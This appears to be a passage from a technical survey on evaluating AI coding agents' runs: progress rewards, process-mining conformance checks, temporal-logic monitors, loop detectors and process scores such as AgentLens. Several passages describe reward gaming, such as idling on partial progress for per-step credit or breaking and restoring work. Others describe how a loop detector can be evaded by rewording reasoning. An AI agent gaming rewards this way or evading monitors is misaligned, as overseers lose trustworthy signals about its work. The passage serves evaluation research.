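If the ten tests in the bug fix were ten equal subgoals, the edits would score 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, totalling 0.3. The time-out at step 9 would probably count as a failed action and incur a 0.1 penalty, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Fan and colleagues' labelling rule, which treats unavoidable outside failures as neutral, would be fairer here.

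Chen and colleagues also prove that if a progress reward depends only on progress before and after each action, it must be a difference in potential for every cycle to earn zero total reward. Suppose every cycle does earn zero, and let h(x) be the reward for going from zero progress to x. Going from x back to zero must then earn −h(x). Now consider a cycle from zero to x, to y, and back to zero. The first move earns h(x) and the last earns −h(y), so the middle move must earn h(y) − h(x), which is a difference in potential.

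The researchers compared this reward with one that gives credit for current progress at every step. Under the second reward, an agent can score higher by keeping partial results and never answering. With ten equal subgoals and a 20-step limit, an agent that completes nine subgoals at the first step and then idles receives 0.9 × 20 = 18, while one that progresses steadily and finishes at step 20 receives 10.5.

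A small model trained with the net-progress reward completed 25.8 percent of 500 tasks, compared with 22.6 percent when trained with the per-step reward. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The model completed 23.8 percent when trained with no progress reward, so the per-step reward appears to have been worse than none. However, the model trained without a progress reward satisfied slightly more individual subgoals than the one trained on net progress, 54.1 percent against 51.8. The experiment didn't include a reward that counts only gains, so it doesn't show how often agents would learn to break and restore their own work.

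An agent that breaks and restores a file twenty times ends with the same net progress as one that leaves it alone. A monitor should therefore record gains and losses separately. For the bug fix, it would record 7 tests gained and 4 lost.

### Progress models for robots and navigation

Robots often have no tests to run, so researchers train models to estimate progress from images. In *The Regretful Agent*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2019) used such estimates to decide when an agent should turn back. The agent follows written directions by choosing among views of its surroundings. After each move, it compares its new progress estimate with the previous one. If the estimate has dropped, the agent is more likely to return to its last location. It learns during training how much weight to give the change.

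The agent also stores its latest estimate for every place it has visited, and unvisited places get a value of 1 to encourage exploration. In one example, its current estimate was 0.29, and the stored values for two visited places were 0.21 and 0.31. It chose an unvisited direction, and the estimate rose to 0.52. After the agent returns to an earlier place, the software blocks the move that would send it back to the place it just left. Its success rate was 5 percentage points higher than that of earlier agents that also chose one move at a time, and it scored 8 points higher on a measure that also rewards short routes.

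This approach works if the same state always means the same progress, which isn't true of many robot tasks. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move several blocks, each to a mat and then back to its original position. After the first round trip, the table looks as it did at the start, although part of the job is complete. A model that scores only the current state would miss that progress, but it would score the restored file in the bug fix correctly, because restoring the file returns progress to its earlier value.

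The researchers tested five progress models on 120 recordings of 24 tasks that needed this kind of context. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points. In one recording, a robot pressed the same button eight times, and the model gave nearly the same score to each press. In another, the model put progress at 78 percent when the robot had inserted one of three tubes. Access to the whole recording didn't solve the problem, because the models still had to identify which earlier events mattered.

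The average error fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points when the researchers told the models which subtask was under way and where it began and ended on the progress scale. Much of this improvement came from giving the models the subtask's position on the scale. When each model started from its own estimate for the end of the previous subtask, the error fell by 55 to 70 percent for three models, but by only 30 percent for a fourth and 7 percent for the fifth.

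Zhang and colleagues then used general-purpose models to supply the context automatically. One of these models identifies the current step, the unchanged progress model scores it, and another general-purpose model checks whether the step is finished. This cut the error by 63 percent. A coding agent's tracker could similarly keep a list of completed subtasks alongside its score for the current files, so that reverting to an earlier state wouldn't make it lose track of work whose results are elsewhere.

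Recordings of successful runs contain few examples of lost progress. A developer can create some by playing part of a recording backwards and assigning progress labels that fall as the scene rewinds. Training on mirrored sequences failed in *Rethink Before You Execute*, which showed that elapsed time can't supply these labels. Rewound recordings also can't show every kind of loss. A cup being lifted off a table looks plausible in reverse, but no successful recording played backwards looks like a cup slipping and breaking.

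## Checking a run against an expected order of steps

An order check compares a run with a plan to show whether the agent followed a required procedure, such as testing a program before submitting it. A progress score doesn't show this. For the bug fix, the plan is again read, test, edit, test, submit.

### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, can compare a run's tool calls with a plan in three ways. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, exact match, the default, requires the same calls in the same order and no others. In-order match requires every planned call in the planned order but allows other calls in between. Any-order match requires only that every planned call appears. Each method scores a run 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. *Trajectory Evaluator*, from another toolkit called Strands Agents, provides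 the same three comparisons to a language model that grades the run.

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* adds precision, the share of the run's calls that also appear in the plan, and recall, the share of the plan's calls that also appear in the run. The table shows all five metrics, comparing calls by tool name only, for the bug fix and for a worse run in which the agent submits right after the second edit, when half the tests fail.

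| Metric | Bug fix | Submitted after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 1 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |

In-order match accepts the recovery, which exact match rejects. But no metric here scores the recovered run above the broken one, and precision scores the recovered run lower because the restore isn't in the plan. Pointless repetition also raises precision, since every test run counts as a planned call. Fifty more test runs would raise the bug fix's precision from 0.91 to 0.98. ADK reports the number of tool calls separately but doesn't use it to pass or fail a run, so somebody has to look at the number to notice a loop.

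Comparing arguments as well as tool names makes matching much stricter. If the plan contains the whole fix as one edit and the agent writes it in two, neither edit matches, so the run fails even any-order matching. Comparing arguments works better for calls with one right input, such as a customer's account number, than for code.

### Event logs and directly-follows graphs

Process mining developed around business records such as orders and insurance claims, and it handles repetition in more detail. It starts from an event log, which records each run as a sequence of events. Each event has at least a run identifier, an activity name and a time. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) made such a log from 290 runs of a small calculator application with three agents, all with the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The process model mined from the log showed that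 one agent sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The logs showed that the language model had added the parentheses itself. In most runs, the manager agent did the arithmetic instead of delegating it.

The researchers named each activity by combining the agent's name with the tool's name. This choice determines which repeats the analysis can find. If every edit is called "edit", the three edits in the bug fix count as one activity done three times. If the name includes the full text of the edit, they count as three unrelated activities, and two runs will rarely share an edit. *Semantic Feature Analysis* describes a tool that names activities automatically by treating all model calls with the same standing instructions as one activity.

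The set of activities can also change. Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* that process mining usually assumes a roughly fixed set, while agents gain and lose tools. If a developer adds a restore tool, every use of it will count as a deviation until somebody updates the process model.

The simplest model of a log is a directly-follows graph. It has one node for each activity, and an arrow from A to B if B ever came immediately after A. The bug fix gives seven arrows:

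| Arrow | Times |
|---|---|
| Read → test | 1 |
| Test → edit | 2 |
| Edit → test | 3 |
| Test → restore | 1 |
| Restore → edit | 1 |
| Test → test | 1 |
| Test → submit | 1 |

The arrows between edit and test form a loop, and the arrow from test to itself is the retry. The graph also allows sequences that never happened. An agent could read the file, run the tests and submit without changing anything, and its run would still follow the arrows. The graph allows this because it uses the same node for tests run before the first edit and tests run after it.

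Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built graphs of this kind from twelve public collections of agent runs. They first arranged the runs as a tree, with a separate node for each distinct beginning of a run, and then merged all nodes reached by the same activity. The tree has no loops, but merging can create them, for example when a search at step 2 and a search at step 4 become the same node. The resulting models have only 7 to 43 states, one for each activity plus a starting state, yet new runs seldom contain a step that the model doesn't allow.

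These models constrain the order of steps. On the collections tested, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. But they check each step only against the one before it, so they never flag a run for repeating an allowed loop. A run's fit to the model doesn't indicate that it succeeded, because the researchers built the model from both failed and successful runs. The way runs moved through the model's states did help predict failure, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 (0.5 is chance, and 1 means every failed run ranks above every successful one).

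Such a model can omit rare recoveries. Cho and colleagues delete any arrow seen only once in the collection, unless it is the only way out of its state. If only one agent had restored a file after a test, the next one to do so would appear to deviate. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a branch that occurs in a share p of runs, Fournier and colleagues say a developer needs n runs, where (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. A recovery that happens in 1 percent of runs requires 299. To be equally sure of seeing it in two runs, so that its arrow is not deleted, a developer needs about 470.

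An arrow shows that one activity followed another, but the order may have been accidental. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) accepts a dependency only if a later call uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one. On travel-assistant dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies, this rule scored about 0.94 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Assuming that each call depends on the one before scored 0.71. A plan copied from the arrows would therefore impose many unnecessary orderings. In the bug fix, for instance, the agent could just as well have run the tests before reading the file.

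### Scoring deviations with alignments

Conformance checking compares a run with a model of how it should go. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) divides the main techniques into checking separate rules, replaying the run on the model, and aligning the two. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art.

An alignment pairs the steps of a run with the steps of one path through the model. As *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines it, a step that appears on only one side is paired with a blank. Each blank has a cost, and the checker looks for the alignment with the lowest total. This is one for the bug fix and the plan:

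| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | read | test | edit | test | edit | test | restore | edit | test | test | submit |
| Plan | read | test | edit | test | – | – | – | – | – | – | submit |

If every blank costs 1, the total is 6. A common formula for fitness divides the total by the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (alignment cost) ÷ (length of the run + length of the model's shortest path)

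The run has 11 steps and the plan has 5, so the fitness is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625.

Other alignments give the same score. For example, the plan's edit and second test could match steps 8 and 10, leaving steps 3 to 7 and step 9 unmatched. The list of deviations would then include the first edit, which was correct, and omit the last one. The score is therefore more reliable than the list of deviations.

A developer can also loosen the model to allow for backtracking:

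| Model | Unmatched steps | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Read, test, edit, test, submit | 6 | 0.625 |
| Edit and test can repeat as a pair | 2 (the restore and the repeated test) | 0.875 |
| Restores and repeated tests are also allowed | 0 | 1 |

The last model fits the bug fix perfectly, but it also accepts any number of loops. A run that edits, tests and restores a thousand times before submitting also has a fitness of 1. A long run scores well even if it never submits. After 1,000 steps of otherwise permitted editing and testing, the only unmatched step is the missing submission, so the fitness is 1 − 1/1,005, or 0.999. An agent that reads, tests, edits and submits without a final test gets 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Because the penalty is divided by length, an omission lowers the score less the longer the agent loops.

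Fitness measures how much of a run the model can reproduce. Precision in process mining measures how little else the model allows, which is different from the fraction Google Cloud calls precision. When Cho and colleagues ran standard mining algorithms on agent logs, they got "flower models", which permit almost any activity at almost any time. The models' precision ranged from 0 to 0.80 across the collections. To tighten a model by hand, a developer can cap the number of rounds or penalize a skipped test more than a repeated one.

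### Short loops, rework and cancellation

Some algorithms that build models from logs handle short loops incorrectly. The alpha algorithm, one of the earliest, models A as leading to B if B sometimes directly follows A and A never directly follows B. If both orders occur, it treats the two activities as parallel. In the bug fix, a test directly follows an edit three times and an edit directly follows a test twice, so the algorithm would model editing and testing as independent.

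The later heuristics miner, the kind of algorithm that Fournier and colleagues used, checks for such loops explicitly. It counts how often one activity comes between two occurrences of the other, then divides that count by the count plus one. The bug fix contains edit–test–edit once and test–edit–test twice, so the count is 3 and the result is 3/4. The result approaches 1 as the alternation continues, whether or not the code is improving.

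Rework means redoing work because the first result wasn't good enough. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) checked 371 cases from a simulated coffee shop, in which 18 practitioners dealt with four agents and some of the failures were deliberate. In one deviation, the barista agent skipped the estimate of preparation time and then called the tool for remaking an item. The check classed the remake as an unexpected insertion. Remaking a wrong drink is the right response, so a list of tool names isn't enough to tell whether the remake was an error. Somebody would also need to know what happened to the first drink.

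An alignment also doesn't account for a restore cancelling an edit. Against the linear plan, it counts the damaging edit, the test that exposed the damage and the restore that removed it as three separate deviations. One remedy is to remove cancelled work before checking. Without steps 5 to 7, the bug fix has eight steps, and only the repeated test fails to match the model with repeating edits and tests. Its fitness rises from 0.875 to 0.92.

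El Yadouni and Li clean logs in a similar way. If an agent repeats a call with different arguments until one works, they keep only the last call, and they delete a step only when they have positive evidence that it was unnecessary. They want to turn old runs into reusable programs, so they don't need the failed attempts. An overseer should also keep the original log, because the cleaned log wouldn't show it if the agent had copied a password to a public page at step 5.

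### Graphectory's nodes, loops and phases

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Graphectory, a graph that keeps more detail about each step an agent takes. Each node is a distinct action, meaning a command and its arguments. When the agent repeats an action, the graph gets an arrow back to the existing node (a back edge). The node stores every step at which the action occurred, whether it succeeded each time, and what the agent observed. A second set of arrows links folders to the files and code inside them, which shows when an agent goes into one folder, backs out and tries another.

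The loop count is the number of times an agent repeats an earlier action. In the bug fix, the five test runs share one node, so the loop count is 4. Restoring the file doesn't add to the count because it is a new command, even though it brings back an old version. The count therefore leaves out the only real backtrack and consists mostly of sensible checks after edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can't show on their own whether effort was useful.

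They also assign each action to a phase: localization (finding the bug), patching or validation. The assignment depends on context, so running tests counts as localization before the first patch and as validation afterwards. Merging consecutive steps in the same phase turns the bug fix into LPVPVPV.

In a real run on a Django bug, SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, produced L₅P₅LPV. It spent five steps locating the bug (L) and five patching the code (P), the last two of which repeated a failed edit. It then looked at the file again, made a working edit and tested it (V). The researchers compare such sequences with the order in the agent's instructions, LPV, and allow the agent to return to earlier phases. This run complies, as does the bug fix. LPL doesn't comply because it lacks validation, and PLV doesn't because it starts with patching.

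A move to an earlier phase, such as from validation to patching, is a "strategic backtrack". The researchers attribute it to poor reasoning or tool use if the last action before the move failed, and treat it as an ordinary revisit if that action succeeded. In one run on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent made a successful edit and then reread the code, which was an ordinary revisit. It then ran a script, found the bug was still there and went back to editing. The method marked this second backtrack as a sign of inefficiency, and the agent's recorded reasoning confirmed that the previous edit had been wrong.

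A single success-or-failure value can't distinguish unfinished work from damage. In the bug fix, the agent returned to editing twice, first after the number of passing tests rose from seven to nine and again after it fell to five. If a test run counts as a failure whenever any test fails, both returns look inefficient. Comparing the number of passing tests with the previous run's would tell them apart.

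### Resolved and unresolved runs

Liu and colleagues ran two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 4,000 runs in total. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that 27 of these runs were empty.

Unresolved runs had larger graphs and more repeated actions than resolved ones. The difference was statistically significant for most pairs of agent and model. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which read widely and tested its patches several times even on tasks it solved. Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, while unresolved ones often ended in localization or patching.

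The researchers also looked for the longest phase pattern shared by at least 30 percent of runs in each group. These are the patterns for SWE-agent on tasks of medium difficulty, where a small number is the minimum length of a phase:

| Model | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral (small, open-weight) | L, then PV twice | L₂, then PV three times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | L₆PVLV | L₇PVLV |

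Devstral's unresolved runs had an extra round of patching and validation. Claude's resolved and unresolved runs followed almost identical patterns, so a monitor that checked only the order of phases could hardly tell them apart.

Repetition may also be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of failure. In the study, graphs were larger for tasks that would take a human longer, and agents fail more often on hard tasks. Some unresolved runs may also have ended in the middle of a phase because they hit a limit, which was $2 per task for SWE-agent and 100 iterations for OpenHands.

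To find wasteful behavior, Liu and colleagues inspected 15 percent of the graphs by hand, defined nine patterns and searched all the runs for them. In one pattern, every edit to a file fails. One agent made 183 attempts on the same file before it reached the cost limit. In another pattern, EditReversion, the agent undoes a successful edit, meaning one where the edit command worked, even if the new code was wrong. This pattern was more common in unresolved runs. In the researchers' example, the agent edited a file, saw tests fail and restored the original. The same search would flag step 7 of the bug fix, the most useful step in that run.

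None of the nine patterns belongs to the validation phase. The automatic search flagged some behavior there, but the researchers inspected it and judged none of it inefficient. This is a good reason not to penalise an agent just for rerunning tests.

A reviewer may want to find a loop quickly even when it isn't a fault. Jyu and colleagues gave five people two sets of 25 runs and asked them to find, for example, a run that repeated a command at least 20 times. In ten minutes with a text viewer, they got 2 of 25 answers right. With the graphs, they got 21. Everyone used the text viewer first and the tasks favored visual search, so the graphs' true advantage is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues also used their graphs to interrupt agents during live runs.

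### Temporal rules and AgentLTL

A developer can write a few rules and leave everything else open instead of modeling the whole process. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "at every point from now on", and F means "now or at some later point". For example, G(search → F cite) requires that a citation eventually follow every search.

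For the bug fix, G(edit → F test) requires a test at some point after every edit. The run satisfies this rule despite the restore and the retry. In-order match accepted both this run and the broken run that stops after step 5, but the broken run violates the rule because no test follows the second edit.

Some rules can be settled while the agent is still working:

| Rule | Can a monitor confirm it mid-run? | Can a monitor rule it out mid-run? |
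|---|---|---|
| The goal is reached at some point | Yes | No |
| The agent never publishes a password | No | Yes |
| Every edit is eventually followed by a test | No | No |
| The goal holds at the end | No | No |

Suppose the goal is that at least nine tests pass. The first edit achieves this, so "the goal is reached at some point" is true from then on, even after the second edit breaks the code. This is the logical equivalent of best-so-far progress. "The goal holds at the end" is undecided until the last step, since any edit could achieve the goal or lose it. A step can break the password rule but can't permanently satisfy it, and restoring the file doesn't undo the violation.

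AgentLTL can check a tool call before the agent executes it, but only against rules that have a "bad prefix", a beginning of a run that no later step can make compliant. It checks other rules after the run ends, which may be too late. To check the final state in time, a developer can require that, before the agent submits, the latest test run has passed and no edits have followed it. Breaking this rule creates a bad prefix, so the monitor can block the submission. The bug fix would pass this check at step 11, but the broken run would fail it.

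AgentLTL's ready-made conditions need care when a run repeats steps. "Before" compares only the first occurrence of each tool, so the test at step 2, which the agent ran before changing anything, satisfies the rule that testing comes before submission. "Called" is true if the agent used the tool anywhere in the run. A rule about what follows each edit needs a custom condition that checks one position at a time.

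A run's compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the rules it broke divided by the weight of all the rules. Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark gives a weight of 4 to the rule for overall order, which allows extra calls, and 3 to each exact call count. Suppose a developer scores the bug fix with one order rule and an exact count for each of the plan's four tools, for a total weight of 16. The extra edits and tests break two counts, so the score is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625, which is the same as the linear plan's fitness by coincidence. The language also supports "at least" and "at most" counts. With minimum counts instead of exact ones, the bug fix would score 1. Adding a maximum of 20 test runs, for example, would still catch an endless loop.

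The researchers tested seven models on twelve procedures built from simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Models that followed the procedure more closely often weren't more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 94 percent of the time with an average compliance of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right only 43 percent of the time with a compliance of 0.87. Compliance also depended on whether an agent had a chance to correct itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance rose from 0.60 to 0.87 when the software blocked bad calls with a warning, but fell to 0.53 when repeated violations ended the run.

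Elkoussy and Perez then trained a small model with compliance as half of its reward. Another quarter depended on how closely the run matched a reference. This part falls quickly with each extra call: one retry cuts it from 1 to 0.37, and the six extra steps in the bug fix would cut it to about 0.002. The trained model's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13 to 57 percent, with far fewer calls. But the benchmark's tools always return the same result for the same input and change nothing outside the run, so the agents had no time-outs to retry and no damage to undo. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a reward would also teach agents to stop recovering from errors.

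## Telling useful retries from unproductive loops

An agent in a loop keeps repeating actions that can't help, but a useful retry can look the same in a list of commands. In the bug fix, the agent runs one test command five times. The run at step 10 replaces a result lost to a time-out, and each of the others checks a new version of the code.

### Loop detectors in deployed agents

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes the rules this open-source agent applies by default. The software checks everything since the user's last message and can stop the run if it finds one of five patterns.

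| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 times |
| Same action with an error each time | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent in a row, with no user input or real progress | 3 messages |
| Two action-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |
| Errors from overfilling the model's context | Repeated |

Steps 9 and 10 of the bug fix don't trigger any of these rules. The commands match, but there are only two and their results differ. If the tests had timed out three times in a row and the log had recorded each time-out as an error, the third would have triggered the second rule, even if the machine was busy and a fourth attempt would have passed.

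The rules compare the agent's written reasoning as well as its command, so an agent can repeat a command without triggering any rule if it words its reasoning differently each time. Liu and colleagues saw an agent make 183 failed attempts on one file, and the rules could also miss that agent if it varied the text of each edit.

Comparing results as well as calls can keep a detector from flagging an agent that is waiting for a slow job. If an agent checks the job's status every minute and the reply is always "running", the fourth check matches OpenHands' first rule. If the reply includes a rising percentage, the results differ and the rule doesn't apply. A detector that compares only the calls would flag both. According to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a source file from another agent, Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI detects loops by comparing only the tool names and arguments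 of consecutive calls, tells the model to step back at the first detection, and stops the run at the second.

*Doom Loop Detection*, from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, also recommends a graded response, observing the second identical call, blocking the third and stopping the run at the sixth. Under these settings, step 10 of the bug fix would still run. Developers can soften the response for tools they know are harmless to repeat.

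Gemini CLI also uses a separate model to check the agent's recent turns for loops. This check wrongly flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced the problem partly to the checking model not receiving the user's request or any instruction to compare arguments, so edits to different files looked like repetition.

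The revised check includes the request, compares file paths and content, and exempts batch work, repeated builds and debugging that makes progress. It starts at turn 40 instead of 30 and by default runs every 10 turns instead of every 3. A loop of slightly varied calls that begins at turn 5 could therefore run for 35 turns before the first check. SandyTao520 does not report how often the check raised false alarms or missed loops before or after the change, so it is unclear whether the change helped overall.

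Gemini CLI is configured to use a stronger model to double-check for loops. Users can turn loop detection off, an option SandyTao520 added in January 2026 because the software sometimes flagged productive repetition.

Some false alarms involve no repeated action. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that a single slow search through a large codebase set off Gemini CLI's loop warning. According to *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, the editor's detector for repeated text cut off a network address written in binary because it contained a long run of zeros.

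### What a matching command leaves out

The text of a command is only part of its input. The test command also reads the code, so the runs at steps 4 and 6 had different inputs although the commands were identical. Conversely, an agent can change a command's text, such as by adding a space or renaming a script, without changing what the command does.

Something outside the agent's control may also have changed. The code was the same at steps 9 and 10, but the second run finished, perhaps because the machine was less busy. The new result shows that the retry was useful.

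A failed attempt can also give the agent new information. If a program stops because a file is missing, and the next attempt stops because a password is wrong, the agent has got past the first problem and found a second. If both attempts end with the same error message, the second probably gave it nothing new.

Some loops begin after a call has succeeded, so the repeated calls aren't retries. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes a model that put five units of a product into a shopping cart. The tool confirmed the quantity, but the model immediately made the same call again. It kept doing so even when the tool returned an error prohibiting repeated calls.

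### ProCAP's test for a useless repeat

*ProCAP* uses a language model to judge whether each step made progress, based on that step and up to five earlier ones. Losing a good result counts as regression. Continuing with a method that has already failed or stalled also counts, unless the agent makes a substantive change or has new information that bears on the next decision.

Suppose a server rejects an agent's request because it lacks an access token. If the agent obtains a token but resends the request without it, the request fails for the same reason. If the agent includes the token and learns that the account lacks permission, the retry has produced new information. A useful retry must change the part that failed, and announcing a fix or switching to a tool with a different name doesn't do that by itself.

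The rules treat waiting as neutral if it is justified and has a limit, and they allow retries for processes that may fail at random. Step 10 would probably count as progress because it confirms that the fix works.

A step that makes progress gets a credit of 0.5, a neutral step gets 0 and a step that regresses gets −0.6. The model also judges whether the agent used earlier information properly and followed the task's requirements, and these judgments can change the final credit. Separate software then caps the credit for any step with an execution error at −0.1. The cap drops to −0.5 if two consecutive steps produce the same type of error and the agent's output, including its reasoning, is identical.

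These limits can override the more careful judgment. For example, one of the error types is exceeding a server's request limit, and the correct response is often to wait and send the same request again. If the agent also repeats its wording and the second attempt fails, the step scores −0.5 or less, even though the written rules permit such retries.

The researchers report a similar conflict in a real run. A crash at one step usefully revealed that the program didn't handle an empty list, but the limit held the step's credit at −0.1. During training, *ProCAP* compares each step's credit with the average for runs of the same task. Late in training on that set of tasks, the average credit for a model of this size was 0.34, so an informative crash would typically score about 0.44 below average.

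The researchers trained two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of office, coding and app tasks. They compared *ProCAP* with a standard method that gives every step in a run the same credit, based on the final outcome.

| Training method | 4B model, average score | 9B model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| Best other method with step-level credit | 44.5 | 59.7 |
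| *ProCAP* | 50.4 | 65.1 |

*ProCAP* had the best average at both model sizes, although the outcome-only method did better in some categories with the smaller model. The researchers didn't retrain without the repetition rule, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The judging model's labels matched those of another AI system only 74.2 percent of the time on 400 steps. Because the judge sees only five earlier steps, it can miss loops that take longer than that to repeat.

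### How AgentLens scores a run

Repetition also appears in attempts to grade whole runs. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, argue that passing the tests isn't enough, because an agent can reach a working patch through trial and error. They use the term "Lucky Pass" for a run that passes but scores low on process.

The researchers collected 2,614 runs by the OpenHands agent, using eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 47 of the tasks, at least five runs passed, which was enough to build a reference. These tasks supplied 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

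AgentLens first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). As with Graphectory's phases, the label can depend on what came before. To check the scheme, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 actions, and they agreed on 96 percent. The automatic labels matched 93.8 percent of the consensus labels.

The software then merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference that branches where the runs take different approaches. It treats equivalent actions, such as searches with two different search programs, as the same, and it never includes the run it is scoring in the reference. The merged reference accepts more approaches than a single reference run would.

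One part of the score, coherence, measures whether the run moves forward through the phases. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

coherence = F ÷ (F + B) × (1 − r ÷ T)

where F is the number of forward moves, including moves to orchestration, B is the number of backtracks, r is the number of blind retries and T is the number of transitions between consecutive actions. Staying in the same phase adds to neither F nor B.

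Sahoo and colleagues' examples of backtracks are returns to exploration. If a return from verification to implementation also counts, and the restore counts as implementation, the bug fix has five forward moves and three backtracks, so its coherence is 5/8, or 0.625. This falls to 0.56 if step 10 counts as a blind retry. By the same count, the run that submits broken code after step 5 gets 0.6. If only returns to exploration count as backtracks, the broken run gets 1 and the bug fix gets 1, or 0.9 if step 10 counts as a blind retry. The bug fix therefore scores at most slightly higher on coherence than the broken run, and may score lower.

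How AgentLens labels a check can also depend on which tool the agent uses. If an agent checks its edit with `cat`, AgentLens labels the action as exploration and counts it as a backtrack, but if the agent reads the same file with a dedicated reading tool, AgentLens labels the action as verification and counts it as a forward move.

Coherence feeds into two different scores. One is for telling passing runs from failing ones, and the other sorts runs into tiers.

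| Signal | Weight in pass/fail score | Weight in tier score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phases occur at the expected time | 0.35 | |
| Coverage of the reference (all paths for pass/fail, best-matching path for tiers) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Match with the steps of a reference path, partly by order | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of the reference's phases present | | 0.18 |
| Similarity of the phase sequence | | 0.12 |
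| Passed the tests | | 0.10 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100. A passing run is Ideal if its tier score is at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2 percent), 785 Solid (69.1 percent) and 122 Lucky (10.7 percent).

### What makes a pass "lucky"

Only some Lucky Passes involve much repetition. AgentLens sorts them automatically into five groups:

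| Group | Runs |
|---|---|
| Brute force: retries or cycles until something works | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accept | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid approach that differs from the reference | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

The brute-force group makes up 3.7 percent of all passing runs. The 15 valid alternatives arguably don't belong among the Lucky Passes, and the overall Lucky Pass rate without them is 9.4 percent.

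A model's Lucky rate is therefore a poor measure of how often it loops. The last column below shows the share of each model's passing runs that fall in the brute-force group.

| Model | Tests passed | Lucky share of passes | Brute-force share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
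| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 16.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 have fairly similar Lucky rates for nearly opposite reasons. Almost half of Opus 4.6's Lucky Passes were short runs that skipped verification, while most of GPT-4.1's were brute-force runs. Telling both models to repeat themselves less would do little for Opus 4.6, because it needed to run more tests.

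### Is repetition a sign of poor work?

The mere presence of repetition points the other way. AgentLens found more of it in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones:

| Pattern | Ideal runs with it | Lucky runs with it | Steps wasted, Ideal | Steps wasted, Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

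The researchers attribute similar findings to length, since Ideal runs are long and thorough and have more room for such patterns. The clearest warning sign is the amount of work lost to blind retries, which was about four times as great in Lucky runs. Cyclic patterns were somewhat more common in failing runs than in passing ones (44.5 versus 33.6 percent), but regression loops and blind retries were about equally common in both.

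The main test of the scoring method also does not settle the question. The researchers chose the weights of the pass/fail score using 278 separate runs, then tested how well the score told passing from failing runs in the main collection, where it reached an AUROC of 0.766. A simpler method, comparing each run with its most similar passing run, did better at 0.805 but gives less detail about where a run went wrong.

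This result supports the claim that the pass/fail score picks up differences related to success. But the researchers assigned the Lucky label with the tier score, using a cutoff of 47 taken from the pass/fail score, and this test didn't check the tier score's different weights. They also didn't test whether Lucky patches were harder to maintain or broke more often later. Rerunning the model on the same tasks would be another useful test. If its earlier passes on a task were lucky, it should fail there more often than on tasks where its passes were Ideal.

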